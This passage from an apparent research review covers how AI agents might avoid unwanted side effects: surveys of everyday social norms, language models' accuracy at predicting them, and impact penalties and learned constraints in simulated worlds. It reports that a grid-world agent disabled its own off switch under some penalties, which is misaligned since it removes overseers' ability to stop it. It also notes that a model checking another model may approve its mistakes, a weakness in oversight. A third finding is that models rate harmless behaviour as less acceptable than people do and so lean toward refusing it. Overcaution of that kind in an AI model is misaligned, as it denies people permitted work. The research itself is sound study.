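The students in the 1974 study were all American. Gelfand, Raver and colleagues (2011), in *Differences between tight and loose cultures*, extended the grid to 33 nations. They call a culture tight if it has many strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and loose if its norms are weak and its tolerance is high. The study's 6,823 participants rated 12 behaviours in 15 settings. According to Catt (2011), *Study rates 'tight, 'loose' scenarios in 33 countries*, the behaviours included kissing, crying and bargaining, and the settings included banks, elevators and funerals. Participants also rated how tight their own nation was, according to a research brief from the Smith School of Business in Canada.

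Gelfand and colleagues link tightness to threats in a nation's past and surroundings, such as scarce resources and dense population. Besides affecting the ratings, tightness would presumably make people react more strongly to the same mistake, so an agent in a tight culture has more reason to check before doing something it is unsure about.

The largest survey of this kind is the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) describe in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. It kept Gelfand's 12 behaviours, added resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone, and paired all 15 with 10 of her situations. In 2023 and 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated random subsets of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale, which the researchers coded from −2.5 to +2.5.

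People in different societies ranked the combinations of behaviour and setting in a broadly similar order. Norms varied far more between situations than between societies, so someone who moves abroad can usually rely on what they learned at home about whether to argue in a library. An agent that has learned the norms of one country may therefore judge many situations correctly in another, but it shouldn't assume that behaviour acceptable in one setting is acceptable in a different one.

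The differences between societies were small but followed a pattern. The researchers scored each society on how much weight people gave to care, fairness and liberty relative to loyalty, authority and purity. Societies with higher scores were more permissive overall, and the score accounted for 57% of the variation in average permissiveness among 71 societies. But the difference was smaller for behaviour that inconveniences others. An agent that adjusted only its general strictness in a new society would therefore make predictable mistakes.

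Gelfand's group had collected its data between 2000 and 2003, so later ratings could show change over about twenty years. In the 22 societies with data from both periods, the average rating rose by 0.56 points for crying and 0.48 for listening to music on headphones. It fell by 0.34 for flirting and 0.31 for arguing. These shifts are modest on a scale 5 points wide, and most behaviour that was inappropriate in 2000 still is. An agent that learned from twenty-year-old text would judge most everyday cases correctly, though it would rate listening to music on headphones as somewhat less appropriate than people now do.

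The samples were not representative. At least 55% of the participants were students, and their mean age was 27. However, the societies' average scores on religious belief and freedom of choice correlated well with those from representative surveys (0.81 and 0.72), so the samples probably capture real differences between societies.

### What people object to

An agent that knew why people object to something could apply the reason to behaviour that no survey had covered. The Global Study asked some participants whether someone who disapproved of a behaviour would mainly see it as vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking sense. Participants mostly chose "vulgar" for kissing in a job interview, "inconsiderate" for laughing out loud in a library, and "lacking sense" for reading a newspaper at the movies.

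The researchers then calculated how much of the variance in each concern depended on more than the behaviour itself. The figure was only 9% for vulgarity, so a fixed list of vulgar behaviours would work fairly well. It was 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for lack of sense. To judge whether something is inconsiderate, an agent has to know who else is present and what they are trying to do. The robot pushing boxes in the hospital corridor lacked this kind of knowledge.

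The same behaviour was rated lower in situations where it raised more concern about inconsiderateness and lack of sense. The correlation between these two concerns, taken together, and the change in rating was −0.95. Part of this correlation comes from the survey's design, because participants could also answer that nobody would disapprove, and they would naturally choose that answer more often for behaviour they thought acceptable.

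In the American study of 2023, Eriksson and colleagues tried to explain disapproval by properties of the behaviour. Participants rated 37 behaviours for how loud, aggressive and pleasurable they were and how much space they took up. The least appropriate behaviours tended to impose a lot on bystanders and give the person doing them little pleasure. Behaviours that impose on bystanders had also become less accepted since the 1974 study. A robot could measure loudness and floor space with its own sensors, which makes these properties attractive for a context-conditioned penalty. But they explain a behaviour's average appropriateness across all situations, which a fixed list can already cover.

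### When the actor is a machine

These grids all cover human behaviour, and people may not accept the same behaviour from a machine. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) tested this with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money with a recipient who has no say. Participants rated how socially appropriate each of 11 possible splits was. In some cases a person made the decision, and in others a language model made it on a person's behalf.

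Participants rated the same splits as less appropriate when the model made them than when a person did. The difference was larger for splits that gave the recipient less than half. In a randomly drawn pair of ratings, one of the model and one of a person, the model's is lower more often than it is higher, by about 16 percentage points for these splits and about 5 for generous ones. An agent that had perfectly learned the norms for human behaviour would therefore be slightly too permissive about its own conduct, mostly when it favours the person it works for at someone else's expense.

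Dividing money in a game is very different from scratching a floor or deleting a folder, so the gap may not be the same size for those actions. The direction of the gap matters more than its size. A designer who bases an acceptability threshold on ratings of people should probably set it a little higher for a machine.

### How well language models predict the ratings

If a language model can already predict how people would judge a behaviour, an agent built on it has less to learn in each new setting. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, using 37 behaviours in 15 situations, or 555 combinations. In 2023, 555 Americans (the same number by coincidence) had each rated 50 of these combinations on a scale from 0 to 9.

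The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate Americans' average rating of each combination. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variance in the actual averages and were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than that of any of the 555 participants. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had average errors between 0.76 and 0.87 points, and each did better than at least 98% of the participants.

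This comparison favours the models, since they estimated an average while the participants gave their own judgements. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mainly reporting their perception of a shared standard. In a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to estimate the averages too. Six language models still clearly outperformed the average person.

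High accuracy over a whole grid is weaker evidence about the interaction. If the interaction made up a tenth of the variance, a model that knew both main effects exactly and nothing else would account for 90% of it. The worst errors are more informative. For five of the combinations that GPT-4.5 got most wrong, the errors of all four models were as follows, with a minus sign where the model was too disapproving:

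| Combination | Average human rating | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Drinking water at a job interview | 5.39 | +2.46 | +2.89 | +1.46 | +1.96 |

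Several of these look like failures to see how a setting changes what a behaviour means. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models treated "read in church" as reading a book during a service, while people thought of hymns and prayers. Mumbling is usually bad manners, but in a cinema it is the considerate way to talk. They suspect that films and novels skewed the models' judgements of kissing. They call these explanations speculative, and vague items such as "read in church" may have confused some human raters too. Still, if they are right, the models were weakest at judging how behaviour and setting interact, which an agent can't learn from a list.

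Different models also tended to make the same mistakes. In the follow-up, averaging the estimates of several models barely improved them. Individual people made much larger errors, often choosing "completely fine" or "completely wrong", but their errors differed, so averaging their estimates helped a great deal. Combinations of people and models did best. When one model checks another's actions, a common safety arrangement, the second model would probably approve many of the first one's misjudgements. A person might catch some of them despite being less accurate overall.

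### Outside the United States

The American results do not generalize well to other societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate the average rating of all 150 combinations in all 90 societies of the Global Study. GPT-5, which had beaten 99% of the Americans in the earlier test, beat 55% of respondents in the average society, with a range of 5% to 94% across societies. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four on this measure, beat 82%.

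Within a single society, the models still ordered the combinations well, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. They did badly on the differences between societies. Their estimates varied across societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. For any one combination, the correlation between a model's estimates and the real ratings across societies averaged between 0.23 and 0.33. In effect, the models had learned one worldwide set of norms and adjusted it too little for each society, often in the wrong direction.

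Accuracy varied a lot between behaviours. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models did better where people's main concern was vulgarity, perhaps because people write about such differences more often. Vulgarity is also the concern that depends least on the situation. The researchers found no such advantage for concerns about inconsiderateness, which an agent would need to understand to judge most side effects.

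Asking in the local language helped a little, but none of the models recovered the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, in either English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth model's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia. An agent whose instructions don't mention a country may therefore default to its model's estimate of American norms.

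The models were no better at tracking how norms change over time. Eriksson and colleagues asked them to estimate ratings for twenty years earlier and compared the implied change with the real one. With headphones excluded, since their spread is well known, three of the four models did no better than chance at identifying which behaviours had become more acceptable, and the fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did somewhat better.

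On average, all four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on the 5-point range. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) likewise found that open-source models overestimated how wrong people would think a violation was, although most closed models came close to human ratings. An agent with this bias would more often refuse something harmless than do something people resent. Models did not show the same consistent bias in a study of broader moral values, which Dolan (2026) covered in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. They overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other nations.

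### From a rating to an action

Survey questions include the setting, so someone rating laughter at a funeral doesn't have to work out that it is a funeral. An agent may have to identify the setting itself, so it can predict every rating correctly and still mistake a live database for a test one.

The surveys also leave out most of what worries designers. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova define an everyday behaviour as a conscious act that some people do regularly, that most people could do, and that is possible almost anywhere. This definition excludes breaking a vase and deleting customer records, so the grids contain almost nothing irreversible. They also do not vary whether the person had permission. Performance on household tasks is a closer test. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) covers work such as cleaning and tidying, where a robot has to use unstated norms to tell which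 object a person means. Even the strongest language models struggled to do this.

Ratings also don't show how people actually behave. In the Global Study, people believed that the combinations of behaviour and setting they rated as more appropriate were more common (a correlation of 0.84), but both measures come from questionnaires. The study did not count how often people actually do things like argue in a library. It did not measure how people punish someone who breaks a norm, either. That is a separate thing to learn, and models seem to misjudge it. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, people preferred restraint towards someone who had broken a norm, while the models were biased towards taking action.

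Averages also hide disagreement. A mean of 4.5 on the scale from 0 to 9 could come from people who all answered near the middle, or from people split evenly between 0 and 9. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, found signs of such variation within countries and warn against giving a country one fixed label. For a household robot, the owner's view matters more than the national mean, and the robot can learn that view only by asking or watching the owner.

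Even an agent that predicts ratings well needs a rule for acting on its predictions. Suppose it does whatever it expects to score at least 5. With GPT-4.5's estimates, it would refuse to read in church, which people rate at 6.43, and would approve of kissing at the movies, which they rate at 4.57. Raising the cutoff to 7.5 would rule out the kissing, but also many things that people accept. The right cutoff depends on how bad it is to refuse something acceptable compared with approving something unacceptable, and nobody asked the raters about that.

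The agent also has to follow the rule. The file-managing agent in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* failed to do this even though it had an explicit instruction and didn't need to predict what people would think.

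## Simulation experiments: impact penalties in environments they were not tuned for

In a simulation, researchers can test whether an agent will leave things alone, without risk to anyone. Survey ratings show only what people think of a behaviour. Researchers can also control what changes between training and testing: the layout, the task, what moves without the agent's help, or what people mind. The main experiments with impact penalties between 2018 and 2024 varied the first three but kept what people mind the same.

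### Small worlds, each with its own tuning

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues compared penalties in a set of tiny grid worlds, each built to expose one bad incentive. They combined three baselines (starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction) with three deviation measures (relative reachability, attainable utility and a cruder measure of how hard it is to get back to the baseline). Each world also had a performance score, hidden from the agent, on which 0 meant the bad behaviour and 1 the desired behaviour.

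One world was the restaurant with the sushi dish on the conveyor belt. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal square and could get there in the same number of steps with or without touching the dish. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone and scored 0.8. Adding a penalty based on relative reachability or attainable utility, measured from the starting state, lowered the score to 0 because it caused the agent to remove the dish, the kind of interference the penalty was supposed to prevent. With either inaction baseline, agents using the same two measures scored close to 1.

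In the world with the vase on the belt, by contrast, the starting-state baseline worked well because the vase starts out intact. The inaction baseline often failed. With the discounted form of relative reachability it scored 0, because the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. A designer who had tested only in the vase world might have chosen the starting-state baseline, and the agent would then have kept the customer in the sushi world from getting a meal. Relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline did well in both worlds, and also in a third, where the agent had to push a box aside without wedging it in a corner.

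In the sushi restaurant, it made little difference whether a penalty counted only lost abilities or also gained ones, but it mattered in a world where the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under some penalties that counted only losses, but not under those that also counted gains.

For every penalty in every world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight scales between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden performance score, so these experiments did not test whether a penalty tuned in one world works in another. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes. A score of 0 in the sushi restaurant means that none of the eight scales helped, while a score near 1 means only that at least one worked there, and finding it required the hidden score, which a designer would not have in a new building. The agents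 also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. Because exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, it is impractical in anything much larger than these grids.

### One recipe for four tasks in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much larger test. The test is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and a live cell with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies. Disturbing one cell can destroy a whole pattern many steps later. An agent moves through this grid, creates and destroys cells, pushes crates and leaves through an exit. A program generates the levels at random, so researchers can produce as many as they need.

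The agent earns reward for building grey cells in marked areas in the "append" tasks and for removing red cells in the "prune" tasks. Most levels also contain green patterns, which the task reward ignores. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 points to the score.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied attainable utility preservation to these levels in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). Their earlier version used many random auxiliary goals, but they used only one here because learning many would have taken far too long. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. That number had no intended meaning, but it became the auxiliary reward, and the agent spent the next million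 steps learning to pursue it. In the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent learned the actual task, with a penalty for actions that changed how well it could pursue the auxiliary goal. The penalty's scale, λ, rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent could learn the task before the penalty became heavy.

The researchers tuned all these settings on an easy append task where nothing moves by itself, then used them unchanged on three other tasks. The table compares the results with those of an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

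| Task | Difference from the tuning task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append, still, easy | none | higher | 28% |
| Prune, still, easy | removing red cells instead of building grey ones | about equal | about 75% |
| Append, still | more green cells to avoid | lower | 63% |
| Append, with spawners | new yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

One group of settings thus reduced side effects on all four tasks, by between about a quarter and nearly three quarters. The rise in reward on two tasks was surprising because SafeLife's creators had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have happened to guide the agent's learning.

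The experiments reused a training procedure, though, not a learned penalty. For each set of eight levels, the agent learned a new auxiliary reward and policy, and the researchers then scored it on those same levels. On the task with spawners, agents also spent their first two million steps on levels from the tuning task. The main comparison therefore doesn't show how the agent would behave in a level it had never seen.

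A second experiment, on the tuning task alone, comes closer. Turner and colleagues trained agents on 8, 16 or 32 levels, or on a new level in every episode. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, but at each number even the worst version of the penalty led to fewer side effects than no penalty. The one-number summary worked well with eight levels but earned less reward as the number grew, perhaps because a single number can't describe so many levels. With a new level every time, a summary of 16 numbers could reduce side effects considerably without reducing reward. The summary that suited a few familiar levels was therefore not quite the best one for unlimited new ones. The agent was also sensitive to the scale's final value. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving entirely.

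Turner and colleagues also tried a simpler penalty, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from the starting state. On still prune and the harder task, still append, this had fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation but also earned less reward. In levels with spawners, the agent usually earned nothing and wandered about. Yellow cells kept appearing whatever it did, so it could not keep the level in its starting state. The starting-state baseline had the same weakness in the sushi restaurant, which has dozens of states instead of the billions here.

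Green patterns counted as worth protecting in all of these levels. If the green cells had been crops in some levels and weeds in others, this agent could not have told the crops from the weeds, because an auxiliary goal learned from random wandering contains no information about what people object to.

### Reusing a learned sense of safety

Amodei and colleagues had suggested in 2016 that an agent might learn about side effects separately from its task, so that a designer could keep that part when the task changed. Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, came close to testing this. They trained two agents in SafeLife. The safety agent had no task and learned only to keep side effects low. The task agent learned its task in the usual way, except that training also pulled its choices towards those of the safety agent:

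loss = task loss + β · (distance between the two agents' action probabilities)

The higher β is, the more closely the task agent has to follow the safety agent.

They then froze a safety agent and used it to train new task agents on other tasks. For levels with moving patterns, they chose the safety agent whose training was least relevant. One trained on prune levels with still patterns guided an append task with moving patterns, and one trained on append levels with still patterns guided a prune task with moving patterns. Both the task and the dynamics therefore differed from the safety agent's training. The researchers also scored the agents on 100 levels not used in training, so the layouts were new too.

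On the still tasks, a borrowed safety agent worked about as well as one trained from scratch. The moving tasks were harder. On the moving prune task, an agent with an ordinary impact penalty did so little that it never learned the task, but agents with a borrowed safety agent did. On the moving append task, borrowing gave roughly the same results as the ordinary penalty, and the task agent finished sooner with a safety agent trained from scratch.

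This is better evidence of transfer than the four-task comparison, because a trained network was moved to new tasks without further training. However, Miret and colleagues reported the best version of each agent from the whole training run, chosen by its results on the same 100 levels, which makes all the methods look better than they would in use. The safety agent may also have learned little more than to hold still, since doing nothing is the easiest way to have no side effects. Pulling a task agent towards stillness would reduce side effects in almost any level, without any knowledge of green patterns. An experimenter could check this by replacing the safety agent with one that never acts and seeing whether the results get worse.

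Every test level used the same measure of side effects as the training levels. So even if the safety agent did learn to protect green patterns, the experiment supports only the claim that side effects can be similar across tasks in one kind of world. It does not test a world where people mind different things.

### Learning the penalty from people's feedback

A penalty learned from feedback can reflect what people object to, and it can be larger for the same action in one place than in another. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) proposed a method for learning such a penalty, and *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) described it more fully. The method is meant for an agent that already does its job well, such as a robot that pushes boxes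 across a room. The owner discovers only after buying the robot that it drags boxes over the rug.

The method gives the robot a second objective, ranked below the task, rather than subtracting a penalty from the task reward. The owner sets a slack, the most task performance the robot may give up to reduce side effects. If the fastest route takes 20 steps and the slack is 3, the robot picks the least damaging route of up to 23 steps. The owner doesn't have to convert stains into seconds, as setting the scale λ would require. The task reward also stays unchanged, so learning about rugs can't corrupt the robot's knowledge of boxes.

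A program can also calculate the slack. It finds the best route, removes every action that causes a side effect, and finds the best route again. The smallest slack that avoids all side effects is how much worse the second route is than the first. If the rug covers the whole floor, no route remains and the owner has to choose a slack. The method can be wasteful, because the robot will use all the slack it has even for a tiny improvement. It also gives the task priority, so Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict it to side effects that are unwelcome but not dangerous.

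The experiments used two simulated worlds of 15 by 15 squares, where the penalty for an action depends in a simple way on its context. In one, a robot pushing a box causes severe damage (a penalty of 10), mild damage (5) or none, depending on the floor. In the other, a car that drives fast through a puddle incurs a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. A statistical model learned from feedback to predict the penalty of each action. In the box world, its inputs were whether the robot was pushing the box and the type of surface. In the car world, they were the car's speed and whether there was a puddle or a pedestrian.

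The researchers compared several ways of obtaining the feedback, with a program standing in for the person.

| Feedback | What the robot receives | Bias or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | the exact penalty for actions chosen at random | people can seldom state an exact penalty |
| Strict approval | a "no" to any action with a side effect | mild and severe damage look the same |
| Lenient approval | a "no" only to severe side effects | the robot never learns about mild damage |
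| Corrections | a better action whenever the robot does something unacceptable | the robot assumes that every other action there is bad |
| Demonstrations | complete examples of the task | no information about places outside the examples, and any difference from the robot's own plan counts as damage |
| Exploration | penalties from trial and error in a simulator | mostly covers the area around the usual route |

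Corrections needed the fewest samples, but someone has to watch the robot constantly to give them. Random queries and strict approval also greatly reduced side effects with 500 samples. Demonstrations did not always do so, however many the robot received. If a person walks round the left side of a table, the robot concludes that they object to the right side, which may not be true. Strict approval became less useful when every route did some damage, because a robot told "no" every time can't tell which route does the least harm. Exploration covered the smallest part of the world but still worked well, probably because the places near the usual route were the ones that mattered for the task.

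Saisubramanian and colleagues used five layouts in each world, with features such as the box, rugs, puddles and pedestrians in different positions. A new layout is a weak test of this kind of penalty because the predictive model did not use the robot's position. Moving a rug across the room therefore made no difference to its predictions. The box world has only six combinations of inputs and the driving world at most eight, so a robot has probably met all of them after several hundred random queries. Unlike the robot on the loading dock, it does not have to judge a combination it has not seen.

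The paper's formal definition allows the penalty for the same behaviour to depend on the environment and on how tolerant the user is. But in the experiments, the penalties stayed at 5 and 10 for every layout, and no second user had different views.

Another experiment removed either the surface type or the puddles and pedestrians from the robot's inputs. Identical descriptions then sometimes brought a penalty and sometimes did not, and the robot was worse at avoiding side effects under the various kinds of feedback. More feedback can't fix this, because the difference that matters is missing from the inputs. If a designer leaves out pedestrians because the car doesn't need them to plan a route, the car can't learn when driving through a puddle will splash someone.

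### Choosing what to ask, and where

Each type of feedback has its own gaps, so a robot could do better by combining them. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a method for choosing which situations to ask about and what type of feedback to request. The robot first groups situations with similar features. In each round, it asks about at least one situation from every group, and about more from groups where earlier answers showed that its predictions were wrong. It chooses the type of feedback based on how much it has learned from that type so far, how much effort that type requires from the person, and how likely the person is to answer.

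In one of the four test worlds, a robot must cross a room containing vases. Breaking a vase on carpet is a mild side effect, with a penalty of 5, and breaking one on a hard floor is severe, with a penalty of 10. The robot starts by assuming that nothing it does is harmful and has to learn this difference from simulated answers. In all four worlds, the method's side-effect penalties were similar to or lower than those of the alternatives.

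In the vase world, the cautious robot's average cost of reaching the goal was 63, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored vases and about 54 for one that knew the true penalties from the start. Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that their method does not substantially affect task performance, but this seems to understate a 75% increase over the robot that ignored vases. Some of that increase was unavoidable, since the fully informed robot also took a much longer route. The rest suggests that the cautious robot avoided more than it needed to.

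The vase robot learned that the same accident is worse on one surface than on another. But as far as vases are concerned, its world contains only three kinds of square: those with no vase, those with a vase on carpet and those with a vase on a hard floor. The researchers sorted the squares into three groups, so if the groups matched these kinds, the robot asked about all of them in the first round. It then acted in a world with the same three kinds. It learned nothing about how much anyone would mind a broken vase on a lawn, or a broken jam jar on the hard floor. The method also assumes that people answer immediately and accurately, and the researchers left a test with real users for later.

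### Changing the room instead of the robot

All these methods rely on the agent to tell settings apart. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021), a person does this instead. The robot plans its usual route and shows the user a few examples. The user works out what damage it would do and alters the room, perhaps by putting a protective sheet over the rug. The robot then plans again. If the change has made its task too slow or impossible, the user undoes it and tries another.

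An algorithm helps the user by calculating what each change would be worth:

value of a change = reduction in side-effect penalty − cost of the change

In the box-pushing simulation, dragging a box over the rug incurs a penalty of 5. A protective sheet costs 0.2 per unit of rug area, and removing the rug costs 0.4 per unit. For a rug of 10 units, the sheet saves 5 − 2 = 3 and removal saves 5 − 4 = 1, so the user should buy the sheet. For a rug of 30 units, the sheet would cost 6, which is more than the penalty for one delivery, but the user could spread that cost over many deliveries.

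After seeing at most five examples of the robot's route, the simulated user could choose a change that prevented all the damage. This worked even in rooms where the robot could not have avoided causing damage, however much it learned. A robot that learned from approvals instead did much worse, but the comparison favoured shaping because that robot's description of the room left out rugs and it was not allowed to take a longer route.

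Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also simulated 10 to 300 cars driving over potholes, each with its own start and destination. Changing the roads reduced side effects for all the cars at once, while teaching them separately would have required someone to supervise every car. The best change depends on traffic. It may be worth filling the potholes on a busy road, while a lower speed limit may be enough on a quiet one.

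The method works only if people are willing to make such changes. The researchers surveyed users about household robots and self-driving cars, with 180 valid responses for each. About 77% would tolerate a robot that sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor, and 74% would put up a protective sheet. Of those willing to use the sheet, 64% would pay $10 for it. About 88% would tolerate a car that drove fast through potholes, but only 57% would tolerate one that braked hard at stop signs. Respondents were imagining these products, and it is easier to say you would buy a sheet than to buy and install one.

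Shaping does not teach the robot anything, so if its owner lends it to a neighbour, it will dirty the neighbour's rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that a permanent change to the environment may interfere with the robot's other tasks or with other robots, and their algorithm assumes that the robot repeats a single task. These limits may be acceptable where the setting is easy to control. The staging file system YoloFS applies much the same idea to software.

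Shaping also differs from the other experiments because it changes the environment. Putting a sheet over the rug makes a push acceptable that was not acceptable before. The robot can behave exactly as it did and doesn't need to notice the difference.

### A test in which people mind different things

A direct test of a context-conditioned penalty would reverse this arrangement, keeping the action and its physical effect the same while varying whether people mind it. The agent would have to tell from a description which kind of setting it is in, and to act in settings it was not trained on. Two 2026 studies, one by Larian and colleagues and one by Villin and colleagues, examined learned rewards in new environments, but they varied the layout or the dynamics and kept a single true reward across environments.

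SafeLife would need only small changes for such a test, because its side-effect score already counts green cells separately from everything else. An experimenter could give each level a description with three yes-or-no entries, such as whether somebody tends the green patterns, whether they are rare, and whether visitors come to see them, which makes eight kinds of setting. Suppose each "yes" adds a fixed amount to the penalty for destroying a pattern. The penalty then has four unknowns, a starting amount and three additions, so an agent that observes its exact size in four well-chosen kinds of setting has enough information to work out the penalty in the other four. The experimenter would test the agent on those four.

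The experimenter would have to change the task in only some of the test levels. Otherwise a failure could come from the new task as easily as from the new setting. Every test level should have a new layout, since an agent that has memorized a route needs no penalty.

The experimenter could compare the agent given the correct descriptions with three others. The first would use the best single penalty for all settings, to show how much the descriptions help. The second would train with the descriptions shuffled among the levels. If it did as well as the agent given the correct descriptions, the descriptions were not responsible for the success. The third would use the true penalties, to show how well any agent could do. The experimenter should count the patterns each agent destroys where people mind separately from its detours around patterns nobody cares about, because a single total could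 hide that an agent had become more timid everywhere.

A harder version would let the entries interact, so that rarity matters only where somebody tends the patterns. The answers in four kinds of setting would no longer determine the answers in the rest, and an agent that added up the effects would be confidently wrong in some of them. The experimenter could let the agent ask a question for a small penalty, and record whether it asks in the settings where its training does not determine the answer.

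## Simulation experiments: carrying learned constraints to new tasks and environments

Unlike an impact penalty, a constraint applies no matter how much the agent would gain by breaking it. Researchers who want an agent to follow the same rule in every task therefore often try to learn constraints. They have tested these constraints in simulation by changing the agent's goal, its body, the layout of its environment, or how the environment responds to its actions.

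### Constrained decision problems

A constrained decision problem gives the agent two separate scores. The reward R(s, a) measures progress on the task, and the cost C(s, a) counts whatever the designer wants to limit, such as collisions. The agent looks for the policy with

the highest expected Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), provided that the expected Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ α

where γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and α is the limit. If costs are never negative and α is 0, the agent may never do anything that has a cost, which researchers call a hard constraint. If α is above 0, the constraint is soft, and the agent can spend its allowance wherever that earns the most reward. The limit applies to an average. Leaving discounting aside, an agent with a limit of one collision per run could cause ten collisions in one run out of ten.

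A common way to train such an agent is to have it maximize R − λ · C, as with an impact penalty, but to adjust λ during training. The program raises λ when the agent's cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The designer therefore sets the limit on damage instead of choosing λ and accepting whatever damage results. If extra furniture lengthens the detour around a vase, λ rises until the agent takes the detour anyway.

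### Inferring a constraint from shortcuts nobody took

Somebody still has to define the cost. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer it by watching people who already know the rules. They assume that the demonstrator's ordinary goal is known, for example to get somewhere in few steps, and that the demonstrator is more likely to take a route the more reward it earns:

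P(route) ∝ exp(R(route)), over all the routes that the rules allow

If a demonstrator keeps passing up a profitable route, a rule against that route would explain why.

Suppose there are three ways to a hospital lift. The way through a supply room takes 4 steps, the corridor takes 6, and a loop past the kitchen takes 8. Each step carries a 1-point penalty. A robot watches five people, and all of them take the corridor.

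| Supposed ban | Chance that one person takes the corridor | Chance that all five do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 0.002% |
| The loop | 12% | 0.002% |
| The supply room | 88% | 53% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

Banning the loop barely improves the fit to the demonstrations, because few people would have gone that way anyway. Nearly all of the improvement comes from banning the supply room. Banning both still fits best, and in general the best fit comes from banning everything the demonstrators didn't do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one ban at a time. At each step, their algorithm discards any ban that a demonstration violates and adds the one that rules out the most behaviour, weighted by probability. It stops when the next ban would improve the fit too little.

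They tested the algorithm on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations. It found most of the rules but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so hardly anyone would have made that move even if it had been allowed. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm had already learned people's ordinary preferences from walks across the empty floor. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also inferred three bans on spots where there was nothing to avoid. In the grid world, such false bans became rarer with more demonstrations.

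### Forbidden, or just not on the way

More demonstrations help only if they include situations where the demonstrator would have benefited from breaking the rule. Suppose a robot follows a hospital porter for a week, and the porter never enters the records room or the linen room. Cutting through the records room would have saved him twenty steps on every round, so he probably isn't allowed in. But the linen room is a dead end, and none of his jobs that week involved sheets, so he would have stayed out either way. The robot couldn't learn whether the linen room is off limits by watching another month of the same jobs.

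If the robot's first job is to fetch sheets from a room it has never seen anyone enter, its behaviour depends on the default chosen for unseen actions. If the method bans them all, the robot stays out and the patients go without sheets. Methods that look for the fewest bans will send it in, even if the staff keep out because of an infection. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), methods generally choose the fewest bans and also assume a known reward, because many combinations of rewards and constraints explain the same behaviour. But the assumed reward can be wrong. If the porter avoids the records room because it is cold, a robot that assumes he cares only about distance will infer a rule that doesn't exist. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) does not assume a known reward and instead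 infers the task reward and the constraint together.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, infer only what the evidence supports. Their method generates routes that are more efficient than the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator was as efficient as the rules allowed, each of these routes must break a rule somewhere. By comparing them with the safe routes, the method identifies a region that is guaranteed to be unsafe, though this may be only part of what the rules forbid. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, instead weigh caution against steps that promise high reward but may be unsafe.

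### Demonstrations from several tasks

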